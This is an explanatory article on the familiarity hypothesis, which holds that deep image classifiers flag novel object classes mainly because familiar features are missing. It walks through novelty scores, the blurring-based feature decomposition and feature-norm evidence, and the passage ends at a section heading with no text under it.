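# The familiarity hypothesis: why deep novelty detectors succeed and fail

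## What is the familiarity hypothesis?

The familiarity hypothesis is a proposed explanation of how deep image classifiers detect kinds of objects that were missing from their training data. Dietterich and Guyer proposed it in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022). They argue that a new kind of object gets an unusual score mainly because the image lacks features the network learned from familiar objects, and that very little of the effect comes from the network responding to what is new about the object.

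### Objects from a class the network never learned

Classifiers had trouble with unfamiliar objects before the familiarity hypothesis was proposed. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, describes a project to judge the health of freshwater streams from the insects living in them, since the mix of species shows which pollutants have been in the water. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the team built a classifier that named the right group about 90% of the time. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects and the world about 76,000, and field samples also contain leaves and trash. The classifier had to assign all of these to one of its 54 groups. When the team estimated in 2011 how well it could tell the 54 groups from everything else, the equal error rate was 20%, meaning that when the two error rates were set equal, it accepted a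 fifth of the unfamiliar specimens and rejected a fifth of the familiar ones. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until this problem was solved.

Insects are a hard case because new species are found all the time. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 90% of Earth's species are unknown. An earlier version of the paper, *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (2025), presents a test set with 59 species, recently collected in the wild, that are likely new to science. New species also tend to look like known ones. An unknown insect may share its wing shape, texture and colours with known species from the same area, as *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

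Here, a known class is a category present in the labelled training data, and a novel class is a category absent from it that turns up in use. Open-set recognition, the task in the stream project, means assigning inputs from known classes to the right class and rejecting inputs from novel ones. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs that come from a different source or distribution than the training data, whether or not their class is new. Dietterich illustrates the difference with two examples in *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision*. In the first, a self-driving car that learned to drive in Europe encounters a kangaroo in Australia, which is a novel class. In the second, a chest X-ray classifier that learned from front views receives a side view, which needs no new label but comes from outside the training distribution.

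Anomaly detection is a broader term. Dietterich defines an anomaly as a data point that comes from a different process than the normal data, such as a sensor failure, fraud or a cyberattack. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) add in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that anomaly detection treats the normal data as a single group. Unlike open-set recognition, it does not require a system to tell known classes apart.

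In image research, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection have differed mostly in how people build their tests. An open-set test splits the classes of one dataset, for instance by training on handwritten digits 1 to 5 and testing on all ten. An out-of-distribution test adds a second dataset, such as pictures of clothing mixed in with the digits. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, considers out-of-distribution tests usually easier, because two datasets differ in their overall image statistics, and less realistic, because a system that reads postal codes is unlikely to receive pictures of clothes. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, found that the boundary between the two fields had effectively disappeared in work on models that learn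 from images and text together, because researchers there had adopted split-class tests and called them out-of-distribution detection. The test matters more than its label, because a detector that separates digits from clothing may still be unable to separate one moth from another. Dietterich and Guyer framed their hypothesis around the open-set problem.

### From an image to a novelty score

A deep classifier uses an encoder *E*, the part of the network up to the last hidden layer, to turn an image *x* into a vector of numbers *z* = *E*(*x*). Each entry of *z* is a feature, and its value is the feature's activation. In commonly used networks, activations are never negative. Training adjusts the features until the network can tell the known classes apart, and a single feature may respond to a complicated mixture of patterns.

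The final layer then gives every known class *k* a raw score, or logit, which is a weighted sum of the features:

ℓₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖ zⱼ

Here wⱼₖ is the weight of feature *j* for class *k*. A positive weight makes the feature count towards the class, a negative weight makes it count against, and a weight near zero means that the feature barely affects that class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

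pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σₘ exp(ℓₘ)

Researchers have built many novelty scores on top of these quantities. Three of them recur throughout the literature on the hypothesis, and all are written here so that a larger value of *A* means "more likely novel":

- Max logit score: A(x) = −maxₖ ℓₖ. The score depends on the largest logit over the known classes, and a low largest logit is the sign of novelty.
- Maximum softmax probability: A(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ. A low largest probability is the sign of novelty.
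- Mahalanobis score: A(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ). Here μₖ is the average feature vector of class *k* in the training data, and *C* is a covariance matrix, common to all classes, that records how the features vary and covary around those averages. The result is the squared distance to the nearest class average.

The first two scores differ because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not on their absolute size. Suppose a network with two classes gives one image logits of 10 and 6 and another image logits of 5 and 1. The gap is 4 both times, so the largest probability is about 0.98 for both images, even though the second image's largest logit is half the first's. An image can therefore produce weak evidence for every class and still get a high probability for one of them, as long as that class is clearly ahead of the others.

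The Mahalanobis score does not use logits. Its matrix rescales distance so that a deviation counts for more in a feature that normally varies little. With a single feature, a deviation of 2 contributes 1 to the score if the feature's variance is 4, and 16 if the variance is 0.25. The covariances also prevent double-counting when two features carry the same information.

A developer turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and flagging every input that scores above it. This can produce a missed novelty, where the detector accepts a novel input as known, or a false alarm, where it flags a known input as novel. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed novelties. Dietterich notes that holding false alarms to 5% is straightforward, because a developer can measure the scores of known-class images in advance and set the threshold at their 95th percentile. Guaranteeing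 that the detector catches 95% of novel inputs is harder, because it requires estimating the scores of inputs nobody has collected yet.

Researchers use the AUROC to compare novelty scores without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random known one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not reflect how rare novel inputs are. If 10 specimens in 1,000 belong to novel classes and the detector raises false alarms on 5% of the rest, it will flag about 50 known specimens and at most 10 novel ones.

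### Novelty as distance

The Mahalanobis score brings to deep learning the older idea that a novel input should be an outlier, a point far from the training data. Dietterich and Guyer illustrate this with the statistician Ronald Fisher's iris flowers, a textbook dataset of three species, plotting each flower by sepal length and petal length. Suppose a classifier has learned only versicolor and virginica, and then encounters the third species, setosa. Setosa petals are less than 2 centimetres long, while those of the other two species are at least 3 centimetres. Every setosa flower therefore falls in an empty part of the plot, where a simple distance measure can detect it. Dietterich and Guyer add that the same two measurements would also identify most of the novel flowers if the new species were versicolor or virginica instead.

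Researchers had good reason to expect the same of images. Distances between raw pixels mean little, since two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. But an encoder turns each photograph into a row of numbers, like the flower measurements, and places images of the same class close together. Decades of work on outlier detection had produced many methods for data in that form, and it seemed enough to apply them to *z*.

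The results on open-set tests were poor. In an experiment that Dietterich reports, Risheek Garrepalli trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and used the other 20 as novel classes. The max logit score reached an AUROC of 0.72. Garrepalli also ran two standard outlier detectors on the same network's features. Isolation forest, which measures how few random cuts separate a point from the rest, scored 0.51. Local outlier factor, which compares a point's distance to its neighbours with the neighbours' own spacing, scored 0.44, so it tended to rate novel images as slightly more typical than known ones. Isolation forest was one of the two best methods in a benchmark of 11,888 datasets that Dietterich's group built from ordinary tables of measurements, so the method itself does not explain its low score here.

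Dietterich attributes the failure to the features. Training pushes the encoder to separate the labelled classes, but not to preserve other differences between images. It may therefore map a novel object to nearly the same point as a known one, and Dietterich observes that no method can detect an outlier that is not an outlier in the feature space. The iris example avoids this problem because whoever chose to record petal length did so without regard to which species would later be treated as novel, whereas an encoder's features come from the known classes alone.

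Distance in feature space has done well, however, when the novel images come from another dataset. Dietterich cites an AUROC of 0.94 for a simple form of the Mahalanobis score, against 0.90 for maximum softmax probability, with photographs of objects as the known data and house numbers as the novel data. In tests by Tan and colleagues, who used a more modern network, a refined version called Mahalanobis++ reached 0.88 on unknown insect species from the same region as the known ones. Distance-based detection can therefore work with learned features, but there is no guarantee, as there seemed to be with the iris data, that a novel class will lie far from the known ones.

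### The hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer first posted their paper in March 2022, and the journal *Pattern Recognition* published it that December. They were responding to a finding by Sagar Vaze and colleagues that a carefully trained ordinary classifier, scored by its max logit, could match more elaborate detectors. This was odd because a logit is meant to help identify a known class, and its formula doesn't describe what normal data look like or how far an input lies from them. Dietterich and Guyer call the combination of an ordinary classifier and the max logit score the "standard model". To explain why it works, they hypothesize that it "succeeds primarily by detecting the absence of familiar features in an image" rather than the presence of novel ones.

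The weighted sum shows how this could happen. A network might have three features that respond to fur, a muzzle and feathers, with weights of 2, 3 and −2 for the class "dog". Real features rarely have such clear meanings. A photograph of a dog with activations of 2, 2 and 0 gets a dog logit of 10. An elephant, a novel class for this network, might produce activations of 0, 1 and 0 and a dog logit of 3. If the other classes have lower logits, the max logit is 3 and the elephant looks novel. The whole drop of 7 comes from weaker fur and muzzle activations. The elephant's trunk doesn't affect the logit because the network has no feature for trunks, since telling dogs from birds didn't require one.

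Dietterich and Guyer's word "primarily" allows for a second way for the logit to fall. Suppose another animal produces activations of 2, 2 and 2. Its dog logit is 6, and this time the drop of 4 comes from feathers in the image, which count against the dog class. Dietterich and Guyer accept that such effects occur but predict that they are small. The hypothesis is therefore about what share of the drop each kind of feature causes, and they tested it by blurring objects out of photographs and measuring those shares. Even the second kind of drop is not fully a response to novelty, since the feather feature exists only because birds were among the known classes.

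Detecting absence resembles checking an object against a list of expected parts. If too few are present, the object counts as unfamiliar, but a part that is not on the list changes nothing. To detect the presence of novelty, a network would need a feature or measurement that goes up when an image contains a pattern unlike anything in the training data. In the 2024 restatement, Dietterich illustrates the contrast with an elephant, which networks find novel because its head fails to activate the features they know, not because it has a trunk and tusks.

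The two mechanisms would give the same result for most novel objects but different results in some situations. If the hypothesis is right, a detector will miss a novel object when the image activates enough familiar features, either because the object closely resembles a known class or because a familiar object appears in the same image, a case Dietterich and Guyer stress in their abstract. It will raise a false alarm when something hides the familiar features of a known object. An attacker should also be able to conceal a novel object by altering the image to raise the logit of any one known class.

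## How do missing features lower the score, and how was this measured?

Dietterich and Guyer measured how much the absence of familiar features lowers the max logit by splitting each novel image's max logit into contributions from different kinds of features. A small invented network illustrates this method.

### A detector with four features

Suppose a network has four features, which respond to fur, snouts, wheels and windows, and two known classes, dog and train. The features' weights, in that order, are 1, 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for dog and −0.5, −0.5, 1 and 1 for train. The detector flags an image as novel when its max logit is below 3.

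| Image | Fur, snout, wheels, windows | Dog logit | Train logit | Max logit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 6 | −3 | 6 | Accept (correct) |
| Cactus | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Flag (correct) |
| Cat | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 5 | −2.5 | 5 | Accept (missed novelty) |
| Half-hidden dog | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 1.5 | Flag (false alarm) |

The detector flags the cactus because the image barely activates any of the four features. The spines have no effect, just like the elephant's trunk earlier. The detector accepts the cat because its fur and face activate the dog features almost as strongly as a dog does. It flags the half-hidden dog because most of the dog's fur and snout are out of view. No threshold fixes both errors, because the detector accepts the hidden dog only at a threshold of 1.5 or lower and flags the cat only at a threshold above 5.

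A feature's contribution to a logit is its weight times its activation, cⱼₖ = wⱼₖ zⱼ. Subtracting the cactus's contributions to the dog logit from those of the fully visible dog shows where the difference comes from:

- Fur: 3 − 0.5 = 2.5
- Snout: 3 − 0 = 3
- Wheels: 0 − 0 = 0
- Windows: 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25

These add up to 5.75, the gap between 6 and 0.25. Missing fur and a missing snout account for 5.5 of it, or about 96%. The other 0.25 comes from the window feature, which the ribs of the cactus might activate slightly. That is the only part of the drop in the logit caused by something present in the picture.

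This was easy because the features had names. In a trained network, researchers have to run an experiment to find out whether a feature responds to the object, the background or something else.

### Sorting features by blurring the object

Dietterich and Guyer ran that experiment on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which annotators marked where the objects are. They used eight of its classes as known and seven as novel, and added images from ImageNet, a much larger labelled collection. The max logit of the resulting network was a fairly weak novelty detector, with an AUROC of 0.671, so there were many missed novelties to explain as well as successes.

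They then made a second version of the known-class images, with the object blurred and the background unchanged, and ran both versions through the network. If a feature's activation falls when the object is blurred, the feature was responding to the object, but if the activation stays the same, it was probably responding to something else.

Dietterich and Guyer summarise this in an on-object score, OO(*j*,*k*), which is the average drop in the activation of feature *j* when they blur objects of class *k*. Presence features have a positive score, and absence features have a negative score because their activation rises. Each score applies to one feature and one class, so in the invented network the fur feature would have a high score for dogs and a score near zero for trains. Dietterich and Guyer set aside features whose score was within 0.02 of zero, since blurring the object hardly changes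 their activation.

Features fall into four types, based on the sign of their on-object score and the sign of their weight for the class. The last column shows how each type affects the class's logit when the familiar object is missing.

| Feature type | Weight for the class | Activation when the object is missing | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Positive | Falls | Lowers it |
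| Negative presence | Negative | Falls | Raises it |
| Positive absence | Positive | Rises | Raises it |
| Negative absence | Negative | Rises | Lowers it |

The fur and snout features are positive presence features for the dog class. A negative presence feature for dogs might respond to a body shape that dogs share with sheep. Because sheep show that shape more clearly, the feature would count against "dog" even though dogs activate it. The familiarity hypothesis predicts that most of the drop in a novel image's logit comes from positive presence features.

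Sorting features by the sign of their weights only makes sense if zero is a meaningful reference point, and in a softmax classifier it might not be. Adding 0.5 to every weight in the invented network changes the dog weights to 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 0 and the train weights to 0, 0, 1.5 and 1.5. The logits of the fully visible dog go from 6 and −3 to 9 and 0. The gap is still 9, so the probabilities are the same, but the network no longer has any negative weights. Dietterich and Guyer point out that their training procedure avoids this problem. They started with weights near zero and used weight decay, which keeps pulling all weights towards zero during training, so the weights of each feature sum to almost exactly zero across the classes (Σₖ wⱼₖ ≈ 0). A positive weight in their network therefore means that the feature supports that class more than it supports the average class.

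### How a network builds an absence feature

A feature can become more active when an object goes away. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to build such a feature. A unit in the network needs a negative connection from an earlier unit that detects the pattern, and another input that keeps it active when the pattern is absent. This input can be a constant, an average over the previous layer, or the activation of a different pattern.

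A unit with a constant positive input of 2 and a connection of weight −1 from a snout detector with activation *s* has an activation of max(0, 2 − *s*). This is 2 when there is no snout and 0 when *s* is 2 or more. If a fur detector replaces the constant as the positive input, the unit detects fur without a snout.

Hesse and colleagues found that networks learn this arrangement by themselves. They trained a tiny network to tell images that contain a green pixel from images that don't. After training, the output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a channel that reacts to red and blue, and a negative one to the channel that reacts to green.

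They then looked for the same thing in networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch, and 0.03 with a patch chosen because it activates the unit least. In VGG19, an older network, the corresponding averages were 2.98, 2.68 and 0.94. Since random patches had little effect, the large drops come from what the chosen patches contain.

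Many units combine both roles. Hesse and colleagues found that ResNet-50 units that matter for a particular class often respond to parts of that class and are suppressed by parts of a similar class. For example, one unit supports "Border Collie" and is suppressed by features of the Leonberger, another dog breed. Hesse and colleagues inspected examples and did not count over all units, but their finding helps explain why Dietterich and Guyer score each feature separately for every class, since the same feature can be a presence feature for collies and an absence feature for Leonbergers.

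### Which features lowered the logit

To explain the score of a novel image, Dietterich and Guyer take the class with the highest logit and compare every feature's contribution to that logit with its average contribution for known images. The difference is the amount by which the feature lowers the logit:

dropⱼ = c̄ⱼₖ − cⱼₖ

Here c̄ⱼₖ is the average contribution and cⱼₖ is the contribution in the novel image. This is the same subtraction as for the cactus, except that it uses an average instead of a single dog. Adding up the drops within each feature type gives four numbers per image.

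For one novel image, number 838 in the test set, positive presence features accounted for 6.232 of the effect and negative absence features for 1.114. The other two types accounted for only 0.050 and 0.130. More than four fifths of the effect therefore came from features that normally respond to the known object and raise its class's logit, but were too weak in this image to raise it to its usual level.

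Dietterich and Guyer repeated the calculation for all 857 novel images and found the same pattern. Positive presence features had the largest effect on the max logit at both ends of the range, and the other types mattered much less. Some novel images activated the positive presence features more strongly than the average known image did. For these images, the features raise the max logit relative to that average instead of lowering it, so the novel object looks more familiar than a typical known one. The cat in the invented network nearly reaches this point, with a logit of 5 against the dog's 6.

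Dietterich and Guyer also plotted detection accuracy next to the positive presence effect, and the two curves rose and fell together. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because the positive presence effect is the largest part of the score, and the score determines which images the detector catches. The comparison still shows that missed novelties and correct alarms have the same cause. They conclude that a better detector needs more specific object features that novel objects don't activate.

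The negative absence features are harder to interpret. In image 838 they lowered the logit by becoming more active, possibly because no known object was there to suppress them. But the background or the novel object could also have activated them. Blurring known objects cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the 1.114 might include some response to novelty.

### Could the experiment have detected a response to novelty?

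All four feature types come from blurring known objects, so the analysis would miss any feature that only novel objects activate. Suppose the network had such a feature for spines. Blurring a dog or a train would leave its activation at zero, so its on-object score would be zero for every known class. The 0.02 cut-off would then remove the feature, and none of the drop could be attributed to it.

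Dietterich and Guyer report that setting the cut-off to 0 has no effect on their results. Every feature whose average activation changes at all under blurring then gets a type, so the features that the 0.02 cut-off left out cannot have caused much of the drop. A feature whose score is exactly zero still has no type, but if its score is zero because no known image activates it (a pure novelty feature), it could hardly affect the logit. Training changes the weight wⱼₖ in proportion to the activation zⱼ, so when zⱼ is zero for every training image, only weight decay acts on the weight, shrinking it to almost zero for every class.

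That leaves features that known images activate at least sometimes and that novel objects activate more. When such a feature becomes more active, it lowers a class's logit only if its weight for that class is negative. In image 838, the two types with negative weights account for at most about a sixth of the total drop. This limit applies to the net effect, because increases and decreases within a type can cancel out.

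If each feature's weights sum to zero across the classes, the logits of any image also sum to zero, ignoring the constants that many networks add to them. The largest logit therefore cannot be negative, even if some features respond to novelty. An image that activates no features has a max logit of zero, which is the lowest possible value and so the strongest possible sign of novelty.

The invented network fits this description after subtracting 0.25 from every weight. The dog weights become 0.75, 0.75, −0.75 and −0.75, and the train weights have the opposite signs. The cactus then has a max logit of 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0, the same as an image that activates nothing. Suppose the network also had a spine feature with a weight of 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for trains, and the cactus activated it at 3. The spines would raise the max logit to 0.3, making the cactus look slightly more familiar.

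The max logit can also be low because strongly activated features contradict each other. A train with a large furry dog's face on the front might activate all four features at 3. With the adjusted weights, the evidence for and against each class cancels, and the max logit is again 0. Measurements are needed to tell whether real novel objects score low for this reason or because little in the image activates the features.

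The measurements mostly favour weak features as the explanation for lower scores. Besides the PASCAL decomposition, Dietterich and Guyer trained networks on classes from CIFAR-100. For the images that a network assigned to a class, they counted how many contributions to that class's logit exceeded a given absolute value. Novel images produced smaller contributions than known images for all ten known classes. If contradictory evidence were the main cause, large negative contributions should have been common in the novel images, and the count would have included them.

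Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, describe a different pattern for out-of-distribution images. They plotted the same products of weight and activation for the airplane class of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Known airplanes relied on a subset of the features. The out-of-distribution images also activated many others, whose contributions varied widely from image to image. Unfamiliar images can therefore produce a lot of activity that has little to do with missing airplane parts. Sun and Li treat this activity as noise because it makes the logits of unfamiliar images more variable and harder to separate from those of known ones.

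Their remedy is also a rough test of the hypothesis. It keeps only the weights with the largest average contributions. Dietterich and Guyer's version removed 90% of the weights, including all the negative ones, yet its AUROC stayed within 0.05 of the ordinary max logit's in five open-set comparisons. Removing the negative weights should have ruined the detector if novel objects were detectable mainly because they activate features that count against the known classes. The method also removes many small positive weights and combines the logits with a different formula, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the negative weights.

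All of this evidence concerns the logit, so the features themselves may still contain signs of novelty. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that the final layer discards some of this information. Each class has many attenuated features, whose weights for that class are close to zero, so even a very unusual activation in one of them barely changes the class's logit.

Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate this with one ImageNet class in Hiera-H, a large modern network. They compared 40 images of that class with the novel images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were similar (8.959 for the known images and 8.143 for the novel ones), but the feature vectors looked clearly different. Because they chose the most confident mistakes, the example doesn't represent novel images in general, but it does show that a novel image can combine nearly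 normal support for a known class with unusual activity elsewhere that a decomposition of the logit would miss.

The suppression that Hesse and colleagues observed complicates the central finding too. Dietterich and Guyer count a weak positive presence feature as a sign that something familiar is missing. In the patch experiments, however, activations fell sharply after the researchers added something to a corner of the image, which would usually leave most of the original object visible. Part of a novel object could have the same effect. An unfamiliar dog breed might have a collie's coat but also a broad muzzle that suppresses the collie features. The decomposition would count the lower activation as missing familiarity, although something present in the image caused it.

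This possibility weakens the claim that the detector responds only to missing features, but it does not make the max logit a general novelty detector. In Hesse and colleagues' examples, the suppressing patterns belong to other known classes, and the network learned to use them to tell those classes apart. A pattern unlike anything in the training data has no such learned role, though it might suppress a feature by accident. It is an open question how often this happens with novel objects, and it can't be determined from the share of the drop that comes from positive presence features.

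### What the blur leaves in the image

The four types also depend on how well blurring removes an object. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves the object's outline, position and approximate colours. According to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), blurring may fail to destroy the information in the pixels it replaces.

A network can sometimes recognise a hidden object from its outline. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects with black or grey shapes that matched their outlines exactly. They then cut each shape into four pieces, moved the pieces to opposite corners, and compared ResNet-50's accuracy on the two sets of images. Accuracy was higher with the intact outline for classes with distinctive shapes, such as sunglasses and obelisks. The colour of the cover may also have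 helped, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) likewise reports that the shape of a removed region can reveal an image's class.

How much a blur removes depends on its strength. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) applied a moderate blur to 800 ImageNet images, which by their measures kept about 35% of the texture information and 66% of the shape information. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of small parts. A mild blur would therefore leave much of the information such a network uses, while a strong one would remove the small parts and leave mainly the silhouette.

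If a feature responds to outlines, blurring will barely change its activation, so its on-object score will be too low. Lowering the cut-off to 0 helps, because the feature then counts as a presence feature even if its activation falls only a little. The smooth patch itself may also activate a feature, which would then look like an absence feature even if it had no connection with the missing object. This is another reason to be careful with the 1.114 that negative absence features contributed in image 838. The much larger figure for positive presence features is more reliable, since it comes from features that lost activation when the object's details disappeared.

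Missing background features may also lower the score. For example, a train's logit can drop when the tracks are missing. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) points out that when the known and novel images come from different datasets, a score can separate them without using the object. It proposes applying the score to regions that contain no object, where the AUROC should be 0.5. A higher or lower AUROC means the background is affecting the result.

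Blurring the novel objects would test the familiarity hypothesis's central claim more directly than blurring known ones. If a feature's activation fell, the feature must have been responding to the novel object, and its weight would show whether that response had raised or lowered the logit.

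## Do novel inputs always activate features more weakly?

In small networks trained on only a few classes, novel images usually activate features more weakly than known images. Researchers have found the opposite in several large networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. This matters for the familiarity hypothesis because Dietterich and Guyer count weak activation among their main evidence.

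The usual measure is the feature norm, which is the length of the feature vector:

‖z‖ = √(Σⱼ zⱼ²)

The fully visible dog in the invented network has activations of 3, 3, 0 and 0, so its norm is √18, or about 4.24. If a logit has no added constant, it depends on the norm as follows:

ℓₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖z‖ cos αₖ

Here ‖wₖ‖ is the length of the weight vector for class *k*, and αₖ is the angle between that vector and the feature vector. A novel image can therefore have a low max logit because its features are weak overall, which makes the feature norm small, or because they are active in a combination that matches no known class, which makes every cosine small. In the second case, the feature norm can be as large as for known images, or larger.

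### Shorter feature vectors on small datasets

In *Open-Set Recognition*, the paper that prompted the familiarity hypothesis, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tracked the norms during training. They trained VGG32, a small network with 128 features, on six classes of CIFAR-10 and used the other four as novel classes. All images had similar norms at first, but the norms of known images grew much more during training than those of novel ones. The norm performed "remarkably well" as a novelty score without any logits. Vaze and colleagues credit Akshay Dhamija, Manuel Günther and Terrance Boult with the underlying observation, reported in 2018, that novel images tend to have smaller norms.

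Dietterich and Guyer collected further examples. Jihoon Tack and colleagues saw the same difference in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without class labels. In a two-dimensional plot of its features, novel images from CIFAR-100 lay closer to the centre than the known images. Dietterich and Guyer made a similar plot for a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. The known classes formed six clusters around the outside, and most images from the other four classes lay in the middle. These plots reduce hundreds of features to two dimensions, so their distances are only a rough guide.

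A small norm could mean that every feature is slightly weaker or that fewer features are strongly active. To tell which, Dietterich and Guyer counted the features whose activation exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 1, known images had about 10 such features on average and novel images about 6. Novel images had fewer at every threshold except the lowest. The count does not show whether the missing features belong to the object or the background, so the blurring experiment was also needed.

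Novel images sit between the known clusters, not far outside them, which also helps explain why outlier detectors do poorly. *Mahalanobis++* (2025), which introduced the refined distance score that did well on unknown insects, shows that the ordinary Mahalanobis score can depend heavily on the norm, or length, of the feature vector. Shrinking the feature vectors of out-of-distribution images made the score miss more of these images, and at about half the original length it missed all of them. Rescaling all feature vectors to the same length reduces this problem.

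### Why training might lengthen familiar vectors

Vaze and colleagues attribute the difference in norms to the training loss. For one training image, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose a two-class network classifies an image of a dog, and the dog logit exceeds the other logit by 4.5. The loss is then 0.011. Doubling every feature activation doubles the gap to 9 and cuts the loss to about 0.0001, so training keeps lengthening the feature vector even after the network classifies the image correctly.

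The effect reverses for an image the network misclassifies. If the wrong class leads by 1, the loss is 1.31. Doubling the activations raises it to 2.13, and halving them lowers it to 0.97. Training therefore tends to keep the activations for difficult images closer to zero. Vaze and colleagues suggest that the network will probably treat novel images as difficult.

In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) derive how long a feature vector has to be to guarantee a confident prediction. A class gets a probability above 1 − ε if

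‖z‖ > [log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(K − 1)] / δ

where *K* is the number of classes and δ is the lead of the top logit per unit of norm. For a probability of 0.9, the numerator is about 4.4 with 10 classes and 9.1 with 1,000. If δ stays the same, the larger network needs a norm about twice as long for the same guarantee. An image can also reach this confidence with a shorter vector, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

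All of this explains why training images get long feature vectors. It doesn't fully explain why novel images don't get them too, since the same encoder processes both. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) address this in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* by working out how training moves the features *F*(*x*) of any image *x*, including images the network never sees:

dF(x)/dt = −Σₘ Θ(x, xₘ) gₘ

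The sum runs over the training images xₘ. gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of xₘ, and it is the same for every *x*. Θ(x, xₘ) measures how similarly the features of *x* and xₘ respond to a change in the network's parameters. In the simplest case, with one training image and a Θ that stays constant during training, the features of an image with a Θ of 0.1 move a tenth as far as those of an image with a Θ of 1.

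Before training, the features of all images lie close to a common starting point, which Huang and colleagues call the feature space singularity. Training moves the features of familiar images away from this point faster than those of unfamiliar ones. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues observed that the features of clothing pictures moved more slowly than those of digits and ended up closer to the starting point. The claim covers only inputs of bounded norm.

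Huang and colleagues turned this into a detector that measures an image's distance from the starting point, which they estimate by feeding the network random noise. In a network trained on celebrity faces, non-face images lay closest to that point, followed by low-quality faces and then high-quality faces. The full detector, which combines several layers, improved the AUROC by about 5% on two large face datasets. But the unfamiliar images in those two tests were blurry faces and video captures of faces, so the result is stronger evidence about image quality than about new kinds of objects. Huang and colleagues also tuned the detector on 1,000 out-of-distribution images for each test.

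A short distance from the starting point means a small norm only if the starting point is near zero. The theory also allows exceptions, because an image from a new class that shares much of the training images' response to parameter changes will have a high Θ and move along with them.

The network that Tack and colleagues trained without class labels shows that a classification loss is not the only possible cause of small norms. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation that treats the norm of a hidden layer's features as the confidence of a classifier hidden in that layer. This is plausible because ‖z‖ is the largest logit that the features *z* could give any class with a weight vector of length 1, whether or not the class has a label. The weight vector that gives this logit points in the same direction as *z*.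 Park and colleagues found higher norms for familiar images even when weight decay reduced the norms overall.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, which is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with six equally common classes, that guess is a probability of one sixth for each. Vanishing features would produce a constant output, because only the constants added to the logits would remain. But strong features that cancel out can also produce evenly spread probabilities, so this pattern alone does not show that the features are weak.

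### The norm also depends on image quality and training

A small norm is a sign of novelty only if known images rarely have one, and the face experiments cast doubt on this. *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) compares people on a watchlist with people not on it. With the original features of a standard face network, the two groups' norms overlapped considerably. Norms also differed between image collections, and image quality affects the features, according to the paper. A poor photograph of a known person can therefore have a smaller norm than a good photograph of a stranger.

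Training also affects how well the feature norm measures familiarity. Haas (2023) found in *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization* that the norm becomes a good measure in a ResNet if all feature vectors are rescaled to the same length during training but not during testing. Without the rescaling during training, the norm was much less effective.

Some methods explicitly train networks to activate features more weakly for novel inputs. The Objectosphere method trains on additional images that belong to none of the known classes, pushing their feature norms towards zero and those of known images towards a chosen value. van den Bergh and colleagues found that this can harm recognition of known classes that the additional images resemble. They trained networks to read handwritten digits and included other characters that looked like a 1 or a 9. With Objectosphere and a related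 method, the features of these two digits also moved towards zero. The networks correctly accepted and classified between 58.1% and 88.7% of the 1s, depending on the combination of methods, while digits other than 1 and 9 stayed above 96.7%. Since the 1s were a known class, their norms fell because they resembled the additional characters, not because they were novel.

Unfamiliar images can also produce strong activations. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses the feature norm as a novelty score but warns that unrecognisable images can fool a network and activate its filters. This does not establish how often ordinary photographs of novel objects do the same.

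### Longer feature vectors in large networks

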